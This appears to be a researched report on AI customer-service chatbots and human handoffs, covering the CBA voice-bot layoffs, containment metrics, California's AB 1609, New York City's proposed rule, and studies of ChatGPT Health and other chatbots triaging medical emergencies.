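The mistake at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, is easier to trace because it was a single staffing decision. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot answers and sorts incoming calls.

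The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But staff said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

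On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary. The bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologized to the staff, who could stay or take voluntary redundancy.

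Even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls a week, they don't obviously amount to 45 jobs. They come to about 44 calls per role, and each would have to take about 51 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

The union was a party to the dispute, and the bank's concession about workloads comes from a newspaper report. But both sides eventually agreed that the bank needed the employees. They may have disagreed about call numbers because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week from staff while other calls increase by more than that.

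### Fewer calls and harder calls

A company can overestimate its savings even when the number of calls falls. Leggett expects chatbots to take over the simple inquiries completely and leave the more nuanced ones to people. The staff then answer fewer calls, but each call takes longer.

Suppose a call centre gets 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 6,000 are simple and take 4 minutes each, and 4,000 are hard and take 12 minutes each. A new bot then handles half of the simple calls from start to finish.

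| | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach staff | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Average length | 7.2 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Staff time on calls | 1,200 hours | 1,000 hours |

Staff receive 30% fewer calls, but their work falls by only 17%. If they also need an extra minute on each hard call to find out what the bot has already done, the reduction in work shrinks to 11%. Cutting staff by 30% would therefore leave too few people to handle the remaining work.

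The calculation leaves out fatigue. Simple calls give staff a short rest between angry or complicated ones, so a shift with fewer simple calls may be more tiring even if it is just as long. Average handling time would also rise, and a manager who judges staff by it would think they were performing worse, although they are no slower at any particular kind of call.

### How the customer reaches a person

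Some of the lost time comes from the transfer itself. Salesforce's Agentforce can transfer customers who ask for a person and can also offer a transfer after a fixed period without a solution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The timer helps customers who don't think to ask, but a ten-minute timer adds ten minutes to the wait of someone whose problem the chatbot can't solve.

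The customer then joins a queue. If she spends 12 minutes with the chatbot and then waits 8 for a person, she has been trying to get help for 20 minutes, but the queue software may record only 8. Companies that measure only the queue can therefore report shorter waits by keeping customers with the chatbot longer. California's new 15-minute limit starts when the customer asks for a person, so it doesn't cover the time she spends with the chatbot before asking.

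Passing account data to the human agent can save the customer from starting again. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, has a virtual agent that can verify a caller's identity, hand work to another company's AI agent, and pass the full history to a person if necessary. If it also passes on the verification, the caller doesn't have to answer the security questions again. In Agentforce, the human agent works in the same console the AI used, so the order and the customer's details should already be on the screen.

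### A transcript, a summary or a question

Chatbots can pass the conversation to staff in different forms. Copilot Studio sends the history and a set of labelled facts. Companies using Fin can add an AI-written summary of what the chatbot tried. When Agentforce escalates an email, the human agent continues in the same thread, with all the earlier messages above the reply.

A customer with a cracked coffee machine might tell a chatbot that she reported the damage in the first week. If the chatbot transfers her to an operator with the full transcript, her remark appears among the chatbot's apologies, a repeated order number and two explanations of the returns policy. An operator with other customers waiting might read only the last few messages and miss it.

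A machine summary is quicker to read: "Customer wants a refund for a cracked coffee machine. Return window has closed. Courier recorded no damage." Every statement is true, but the summary leaves out the customer's earlier complaint, which is the main reason to consider paying her. The operator can't tell that anything is missing without opening the transcript.

The chatbot could instead send a structured statement of the open question:

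- **Decision needed:** whether to accept a late claim for $180.
- **Customer's account:** she reported the crack in the first week and nobody answered.
- **Records:** the courier noted an undamaged parcel, and the return window closed two days ago.
- **Not checked:** the complaints inbox.
- **Reason for the transfer:** the instructions don't cover this case, and the refund is above the chatbot's $50 limit.

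This form takes a few seconds to read and shows the operator where to look next. The line for what the chatbot has not checked is probably the most useful, because neither a transcript nor an ordinary summary would normally include it. The form's weakness is that it depends on the chatbot identifying the right question. If the chatbot wrongly concludes that the customer wants a replacement, the form will state that mistake clearly and the operator may accept it.

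The sensible choice is to put the structured statement first and link each line to the part of the transcript it came from. For a simple case, such as a change of address, the last few messages would be enough. A company could test this by randomly giving operators different forms of the same information and comparing how long cases take, how often customers have to repeat themselves, and how many decisions are later reversed. Handling time alone would be a poor measure, since the misleading summary above would lead to a quick refusal.

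### Checking that the operator has understood

None of these forms guarantees that the operator understands the case. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* found no documented check of that understanding for Copilot Studio, Fin or Agentforce, and it proposes a "tested handover". Before a team relies on the transfer, its members explain what they are taking over, apply what they know to it and identify what is still unresolved. Someone then records the gaps and follows them up. The researchers designed this for teams that take over long-term responsibilities, and they haven't tested whether it works.

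A service agent could do a much smaller version in her first message: "You told us about the crack in the first week and nobody replied. Is that right?" The customer can correct her at once and no longer has to wonder whether anyone has read the conversation. If this takes 20 seconds, it would add 83 minutes of work across the 250 cases that the shop's staff received in the earlier example. That time is worth spending on disputed refunds but not on address changes.

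The researchers accept that such checks take time and that someone can repeat a case back correctly without fully understanding it. Software could also make the check meaningless by drafting the sentence for the agent, who would only have to press "send".

### When giving up counts as success

Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without a human agent. The rate is easy to measure because the software only has to count the conversations it didn't transfer. That count includes customers who closed the window in frustration as well as those who got their refunds.

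In this invented example, a company makes the option to reach a person harder to find and changes nothing else.

| Out of 1,000 chats | Option easy to find | Option hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 200 |
| Customer reaches a person | 300 | 200 |
| **Containment rate** | **70%** | **80%** |

The chatbot solves no more problems than before, but the containment rate rises by ten points and the staff have a third less work. A manager who sees only those two results would call the change a success. The other 100 customers may dispute the charge with their bank or shop elsewhere, and Leggett warned that fed-up people eventually leave. Those losses appear later and often in another department's accounts.

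Repeat inquiries are a better measure. If customers had to come back because the chatbot gave them useless answers, repeat inquiries should have increased, but Klarna reported a 25% drop. However, customers who give up for good don't make repeat inquiries either. In May 2025, Klarna also quoted the same 25% drop and two-thirds share of inquiries that it had reported for the first month, so these figures may not reflect how the chatbot was performing by then.

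A company can estimate how many customers gave up by following up a sample of the conversations that its chatbot did not transfer to staff. For a refund request, someone can check whether the customer was entitled to the money and received it. This takes staff time, but a few hundred cases would give a reasonable estimate. The sample should include both customers who rated the chat and those who didn't, since people who are annoyed enough to leave may not stay for a survey.

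### Who pays when a person finishes

The way a company pays for its chatbot can strengthen the same incentive. Under pricing per resolved case, the supplier earns a fee only when the AI settles a conversation, so the contract has to define "resolved". If the definition includes every customer who leaves without asking for a person, then at $1 a case the supplier would earn $700 from the first column of the table and $800 from the second, because more customers gave up in the second.

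Charging for every conversation removes that reward, but the buyer then pays the supplier for cases that its own staff had to finish. Zendesk, another supplier of customer service software, changed how it treats these cases on 18 May 2026, but PYMNTS describes the change inconsistently. The article's opening summary reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, while the main text says Zendesk counts them separately "and charges them accordingly". Both would be true if the separate charge were zero, but the article doesn't explain this.

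The difference would affect when a shop should escalate. With labour at $5 a case and errors at $20, as before, the escalation threshold is 75%. A $1 fee on every conversation leaves that threshold unchanged. If the supplier waives the fee when a person finishes, escalating becomes $1 cheaper and the threshold rises to 80%. But the supplier then loses $1 on every escalation, so a shop that buys on these terms should set the threshold itself rather than leave it to the supplier.

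## California's law on reaching a human within 15 minutes

On 28 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, usually known by its bill number, AB 1609. From 1 January 2027, large companies must give customers a way out of an automated system and try to connect them to a person within 15 minutes. The law does not guarantee a connection within that time, and it sets no standard for what the person must know or be able to do.

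### What the statute requires

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the law's final text and summarizes the earlier versions. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California. The "customer service agent" who answers must be human, but can be an employee, a contractor or another representative of the company.

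During business hours, all of a company's customer service channels must include a simple way to ask for a person. A menu option is enough, and so is a bot that recognizes a common request such as "agent". The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After the customer reaches an agent, the company must also try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

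These duties apply whether or not the company uses AI, as the National Law Review points out. A separate rule forbids companies from passing a chatbot off as human. They must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

The law defines business hours as those in which the company customarily offers customer service, and says they include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. It is unclear whether this sets a minimum. An earlier version required service for at least ten hours a day, but legislators removed that wording from the main duty.

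The law exempts consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit histories, and hospitals for matters related to care and billing. It also exempts lines that serve only businesses, and telephone and water services that already comply with certain state utility rules.

### One call, minute by minute

Suppose the customer with the cracked coffee machine lives in Fresno, bought it from a retailer large enough for the law to apply, and calls the retailer on a Tuesday morning.

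| Time | What happens | Under AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A voice bot answers and says it is automated | Complies |
| 10:01 | The bot takes her order number and explains twice that the return window has closed | No limit on time with a bot |
| 10:09 | She says "agent" | The 15 minutes begin |
| 10:22 | An agent answers and asks her to start from the beginning | Complies, after 13 minutes |
| 10:26 | The agent can't approve late claims and puts her on hold for the returns team | Allowed |
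| 10:40 | A returns specialist answers | Complies, after 14 minutes |
| 10:44 | The specialist needs a manager's approval and puts her on hold | Allowed |
| 10:56 | A manager refuses the refund without looking for her earlier complaint | Complies, after 12 minutes |

She has waited 39 minutes since asking for a person. The retailer has met every limit and could have kept her waiting longer. The statute is unclear on whether the first wait counts towards the one-hour total, and the National Law Review interprets the hour as starting once she is connected. On that reading, a company could keep her waiting for 75 minutes and still comply, not counting the time she spent with the bot before asking for a person.

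If no agent is free by 10:24, the retailer can offer the customer an appointment at 9:30 on Wednesday. The statute sets no separate penalty for a late call, but a company that often missed its appointments would have trouble showing good faith.

The retailer might not have broken the law even if it left her in the queue for 22 minutes and never offered an appointment. A company shows good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A retailer could probably meet this test if it staffed its phones for a normal Tuesday and got an unexpected rush, but it would find it harder if it had the same queue every Tuesday. The law doesn't specify what share of calls a company must answer on time.

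It also excuses delays due to unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, or to extraordinary situations such as power shutoffs and computer outages. Only the first excuse mentions control, so a retailer whose own faulty software update took down its phones might try to use the second. An outage may also be when the most people need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

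The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail, and the duty to offer a person doesn't apply outside business hours.

### An agent who can't decide

The agent who answers at 10:22 knows nothing about the case because the law doesn't require the bot to pass on the conversation. The law also doesn't require the agent to have any authority over refunds. Any person who provides customer service or technical support meets the definition, even if they can only tell the customer what the returns policy is.

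Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, promised more than the final law requires. When he introduced it, he said that customers deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). He was thinking of people who need help with housing, utilities, health care or travel, for whom failing to reach anyone can have serious consequences. The final law should help those who now can't reach a person at all, but it leaves understanding their situation and solving the problem to the company.

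A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). A union has an interest in companies keeping service staff, though the law lets companies use contractors and doesn't restrict where those contractors work.

The time limit can also favour the less helpful of two companies. One retailer might connect callers in four minutes to staff who can't issue refunds, while another takes 20 minutes to connect them to staff who can. The second retailer serves a customer with a disputed refund better, but it is the one that has to explain its delay to a prosecutor.

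Legislators could have applied the 15-minute limit to reaching someone with authority to decide the customer's request. Companies would then have a reason to route calls well and to let ordinary staff approve more refunds. But they would also have to find out what each customer wanted before choosing an agent, which might mean more questions from the bot. Some limits on staff authority are also sensible, because letting every agent approve any refund makes fraud easier.

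### What the Chamber of Commerce got changed

An early version of the bill was much stricter. It required a connection to a human within five minutes and set up a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from an agent. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid. The 14 April version had a 15-minute limit and required only a good-faith effort from companies, according to California State Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026). By then legislators had also dropped the complaints process, and they later added the option of an appointment.

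The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. In its letter, CalChamber (2026) objected that the five-minute version covered free services, seemed to require phone support, and protected Californians who were temporarily in another state. The final text deals with most of this:

- **Free services.** The law covers only services that customers pay for. It also excludes "services or parts of services" that have a free option and a paid upgrade. A court could read this as excluding only the free tier, or as excluding the whole service, including its paying subscribers.
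- **Phone support.** A company with no customer phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add one if customers can promptly reach an agent some other way. (PYMNTS gives the date as 1 January 2026, but the statute says 2027.) A company could therefore still close its phone line in December.
- **Customers elsewhere.** A student in New York with a California account address is still covered, but only during the company's own service hours.

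The Chamber also argued that handling account problems by phone raises security risks, according to PYMNTS. This is a weak objection to the final law, which lets companies check a caller's identity and doesn't count time an agent spends talking with the caller as waiting time.

Its best argument is that a fixed time limit would push agents to end calls early to answer the next one. Suppose 20 agents work ten hours a day and each call takes 12 minutes. They can handle 1,000 calls a day, but 1,100 customers ask for a person. The company could take every call by cutting the average length to just under 11 minutes, and it may well tell staff to do so. The company would still meet the time limit if agents hurried customers off the phone.

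Appointments relieve this pressure only when the rush is temporary. In the example, the company gives 100 customers an appointment on the first day. Those calls use up a tenth of the next day's capacity, so it has to postpone 200 calls on the second day and 300 on the third. By the tenth day it would postpone 1,000, enough to fill the whole next day. A company with a permanent shortage has to hire people, shorten calls or solve more problems without an agent, and the law favours none of these options over the others.

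### Proving a violation

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each late connection counts, the penalties for 1,000 of them could reach almost $10 million. If a month of understaffing counts as one violation, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $5,000, or 0.001% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

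Customers can't sue under the law itself. The National Law Review warns retailers that customers may still try to use a violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices.

AB 1609 also doesn't require companies to record when customers ask for a human or how long they wait. A customer who waits 22 minutes can time her own wait, but she can't know whether it was unusual. A prosecutor would need the company's own data to find out, and would then have to show that its staffing plans were unreasonable.

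### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that focuses more on evidence and on the time a customer spends with the bot. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he feared AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). City officials call the problem a "doom loop".

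The rule is not yet in force. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), dated 26 November, still describes it as a proposal. Sources give different dates for the public hearing. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* gives 19 November, while Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December.

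| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a bot | If customers would probably be misled | Always, at the start |
| Asking for a person | A simple request | A single step |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment | None |
| If nobody is free | An appointment within one business day | Instructions for reaching a person another way |
| Quality of automated answers | No rule | No repeated, unreasonable use of irrelevant menus or wrong answers |
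| Records | None required | Three years |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |

The proposal covers all companies that do business in the city, according to La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana*. However, it would not apply to some federally regulated companies, such as airlines and national banks. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that customers would not have to explain why they want a person or go through further automated steps.

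If the customer with the coffee machine lived in New York, the rule could apply to the eight minutes before she asked for an agent. The bot explained the return window accurately but didn't respond to her point that she had reported the damage in time. The company's log would also have to show whether the bot offered a transfer, whether she used it, and what happened next. An inspector could compare thousands of such calls and find a bot that rarely transferred anyone to an agent.

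The city's rule has no time limit, though. Its alternatives to a live transfer apply when nobody is available or the queue is "unreasonably long", and companies and inspectors may disagree about whether 22 minutes qualifies. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, raised a similar problem with the rule on automated answers. He asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, Infobae reports. An inspector could check the outcome of a refund request, but it would be much less clear whether advice on how to use a product had solved the customer's problem.

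Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that access to a person will help if that person has to follow a script or lacks authority, according to the National Law Review. The manager who refused the refund at 10:56 could refuse it in either California or New York. Levitin also warns that compliance costs may raise prices. In the earlier containment example, making the human option easy to find sent 100 more customers to staff for every 1,000 chats. At $5 each, they would cost the company $500, or 50 cents per chat, excluding record-keeping.

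## Symptom checkers and ChatGPT Health: advising too little or too much urgency

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A nurse usually does this when someone arrives at a hospital, but many people now do it at home with software. Symptom checkers ask a fixed series of questions and then advise the user to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. General chatbots give similar advice in conversation. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

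A customer service chatbot can transfer a conversation to a human agent, but a symptom checker usually can't. The user has to believe its advice to find a doctor, act on it and describe the symptoms again to whoever they see. No operator is expecting the user, so nobody notices if they never see a doctor.

### Counting both kinds of error

The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, used four triage levels. Patients at level A can look after themselves at home, those at level B should see a doctor in the next few weeks, those at level C need one within 24–48 hours, and those at level D should go straight to an emergency department. Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the condition needs, and over-triage means assigning more. For the decision to send someone to emergency care, the rates are:

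under-triage rate = emergencies given less urgent advice / all emergencies

over-triage rate = non-emergencies sent to emergency care / all non-emergencies

Emergency is the highest level on this scale, so a tool can't over-triage an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) points out that the under-triage rate for emergencies and the sensitivity (the share of emergencies that the tool recognizes) therefore add up to 100%.

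Suppose 1,000 people use a symptom checker and 20 of them have an emergency. The tool catches 80% of the emergencies and sends 30% of everyone else to emergency care.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 16 | 294 | 310 |
| Given less urgent advice | 4 | 686 | 690 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool misses 4 emergencies and sends 294 people needlessly. Only about 5% of the people it sends have an emergency, because emergencies are rare among its users. In a hospital waiting room where 200 of every 1,000 people had an emergency, the same tool would send 160 of those 200 and 240 of the other 800, so 40% of the people it sent would have an emergency.

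Trauma medicine often calculates under-triage and over-triage with different denominators. Trauma centres commonly divide missed cases by all patients who did not get the full emergency response, and needless responses by all patients who did. Calculated that way, the tool in the table has an under-triage rate of 0.6% (4 of 690) and an over-triage rate of 95% (294 of 310), instead of 20% and 30%. Anyone comparing a symptom checker with a trauma target has to check which calculation each one uses.

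Average scores can also mislead. The psychiatric study numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's, so a negative result means under-triage. If a chatbot tells one person with an emergency and two people who could stay at home to see a doctor within weeks (level B), its errors are −2, +1 and +1, which average to zero. The study therefore also reports the size of each error without its sign.

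Overall accuracy depends on which cases the researchers chose. Six language models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50% on those 50 cases but 2% for the 1,000 users above.

### What a needless visit costs

A developer could make the tool in the example more cautious, so that it catches 18 of the 20 emergencies but sends 45% of the other users to hospital. It would find two more emergencies but cause 147 more needless visits, or about 74 for each extra emergency found. By the same reasoning as the cost threshold for language models, this is worthwhile only if missing an emergency does more harm than 74 needless visits. That is easier to accept for a stroke than for a condition that gets worse slowly enough for the patient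 to notice and go back.

A needless visit also does more harm when the hospital is crowded. Ten extra patients on a quiet night lose their evenings and take up some staff time, but in a crowded department they also delay everyone behind them, possibly including someone with a real emergency. Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowding to delayed care and worse outcomes. A hospital with empty beds could therefore reasonably want a more cautious tool than a crowded hospital would, but a national chatbot will normally give both hospitals' patients the same advice.

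People may also learn to ignore the advice after repeated false alarms. Hua and colleagues cite evidence from clinicians, who override many of their software's warnings. It is only a guess that patients might well do the same after waiting for hours in an emergency department unnecessarily.

### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Semigran and colleagues published the best-known audit of symptom checkers in the *BMJ* in 2015. They used 45 vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), divided equally among emergencies, conditions that needed a doctor less urgently, and conditions people could treat themselves. They entered these into 23 symptom checkers, including WebMD's and the Mayo Clinic's, according to *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*.

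The tools listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and gave the correct level of urgency 57% of the time. A tool can get the urgency right even when its diagnosis is wrong. For example, one that mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a heart attack will still send the patient to hospital. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up five years later, describes the 2015 tools as rather risk-averse.

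Semigran's group later compared the same tools with physicians on 43 vignettes. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that the physicians listed the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time. The comparison covered diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much better the physicians would have been at judging urgency.

Symptom checkers improved slowly after 2015. The follow-up cites a study of four symptom checkers that found no improvement on eye problems between 2018 and 2020. Hua and colleagues conclude from later audits that the tools' limitations persisted. Exact comparisons are difficult because researchers chose different apps and defined triage levels differently.

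Some services can pass a patient from the software to a person. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small study, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online version of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. NHS 111 missed one of five emergencies, recommending a call with a nurse instead of a trip to hospital for a patient with acute glaucoma, which can destroy sight quickly. This counts as under-triage, but the nurse might have recognized the problem. ChatGPT and Gemini caught all five emergencies but over-triaged a kidney infection, which NHS 111 classified correctly.

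### Sixty vignettes for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians independently assigned the correct urgency using published guidelines. Half of the 60 vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half were "edge cases", for which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether someone had commented on the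 symptoms. This made 16 combinations for each vignette and 960 responses in all.

Here are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% over-triaged |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% under-triaged |

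The over-triage was fairly mild. ChatGPT Health sent none of the level A patients to an emergency department, and mostly told them to book an appointment they didn't need. It over-triaged 95% of these cases without test results, which people at home rarely have, and 34% with them. It advised 13 of 16 patients with a viral sore throat to see a doctor, but none of the 16 whose descriptions included a negative strep test and a normal blood count.

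The finding that made headlines, the under-triage of emergencies, is based on only two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack in a man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. The other five were among the 32 DKA responses, and all five were in the version with laboratory results.

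ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest how this happened. In the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In some of the DKA responses, it called the condition early or mild and recommended a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. In both cases, the danger is that the patient may get worse within a few hours. These errors resemble those of a model that detects a warning sign but gives it too little weight. A rule that escalated every suspected case of DKA would have prevented some of them.

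The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Including these responses in the main test would have lowered the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The test is good evidence that the tool under-triages certain emergencies, but neither rate is an estimate of how often it would miss emergencies among real users, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

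### "My friend said it's nothing serious"

Some vignettes included a remark from a friend or relative who had played down the symptoms, and others included a false alarm. Among the edge cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one, so changes were four times as common. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for the repeated use of each vignette, and it does not mean that changes were 11.7 times as common.

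The paper's abstract states that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was 21 out of 40, and those 40 include eight changes without any remark. Of the 32 changes with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect when a vignette had only one correct level. Relatives' remarks can therefore change ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, but the test doesn't show that they can stop it from recognizing an emergency.

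Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the test was too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with a Black patient's risk of under-triage being anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than a white patient's.

### When the crisis banner appears

ChatGPT Health can display a banner reading "Help is available" with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The link gives users a direct route to a person, so it is closer to a handoff than ordinary triage advice is. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results.

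The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his risk. In both versions, ChatGPT Health's written advice was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, a level of urgency the physicians accepted.

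The paper also reports that the banner appeared less often for patients who had identified a method than for those who hadn't. It appeared in one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without. These numbers are too small to establish that this pattern holds in general. The blood test comparison is more convincing because only one thing changed, and the banner went from always appearing to never appearing.

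Other chatbots also handle crises unevenly. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8, and ByteDance's Doubao in 4.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design of the *Nature Medicine* study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. At the time, only a limited number of people could use the chatbot.

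The objection is reasonable, because the study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format excludes the hedged advice an open conversation might produce, but argue that real conversations would probably go worse, because patients leave things out and the vignettes contained clean clinical information. Both arguments are predictions, since the study did not test open conversations.

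### A letter or a paragraph

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

They first wrote their own asthma case and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a letter, and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations rose from 0 to 25 with the same change. The two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after a second experiment.

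In the second experiment, they gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats. They also had the vignettes rewritten as patient messages, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency had not changed. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters.

| Vignette | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
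| Original wording, no answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text made the results worse this time, partly because the scale has no level for getting seen the same day. When the symptoms suggested DKA, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The instructions for converting answers to the scale were to ignore conditional advice, so many of these answers became level C, a doctor within 24–48 hours. None of the free-text answers to these emergencies was rated lower than C.

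About 60% of all the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the model didn't know. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to start a conversation, but that a single-turn test scores it as final advice. The physician who audited a sample agreed that the DKA and asthma advice was safe, and disagreed with the original label for the asthma case, which accounts for most of the 51.6%.

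The experiment gives good reason not to quote 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their standard version, which had no remarks or obstacles. But the experiment did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't rule out a problem with it. One physician's disagreement is also limited evidence against a label that three other physicians had assigned.

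Real patients read paragraphs, so the models' better score when answering with a letter is less reassuring than it looks. The models always chose "emergency department now" for the DKA message when they had to pick a letter, but wrote something less definite for the same message when they could explain. A patient who has no ketone strips and feels slightly better may read that explanation as permission to wait until morning. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

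The instructions also affect accuracy. When the researchers added a prompt asking models to consider how serious a condition could be separately from how soon the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90%, the highest accuracy in the paper, though this came from a single run.

### Asking before advising

Chatbots that talk with patients have to ask the right questions. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to measure whether they do. It contains 500 cases that reveal the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model can ask for more information or recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. The correct choice may change as the patient says more.

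When a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", an assistant should ask a few questions and give brief safety advice. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to lie down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, described common causes, and only then asked its questions. Most of this was medically relevant, but a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in it.

The researchers tested 11 models on 269 held-out stages. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives the four actions equal weight and penalizes both missed and mistaken uses of each. Without special instructions, the models scored between 31 and 50. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the scores to between 47 and 63. Even then, when the correct action was to ask for information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, and they often recommended care too early.

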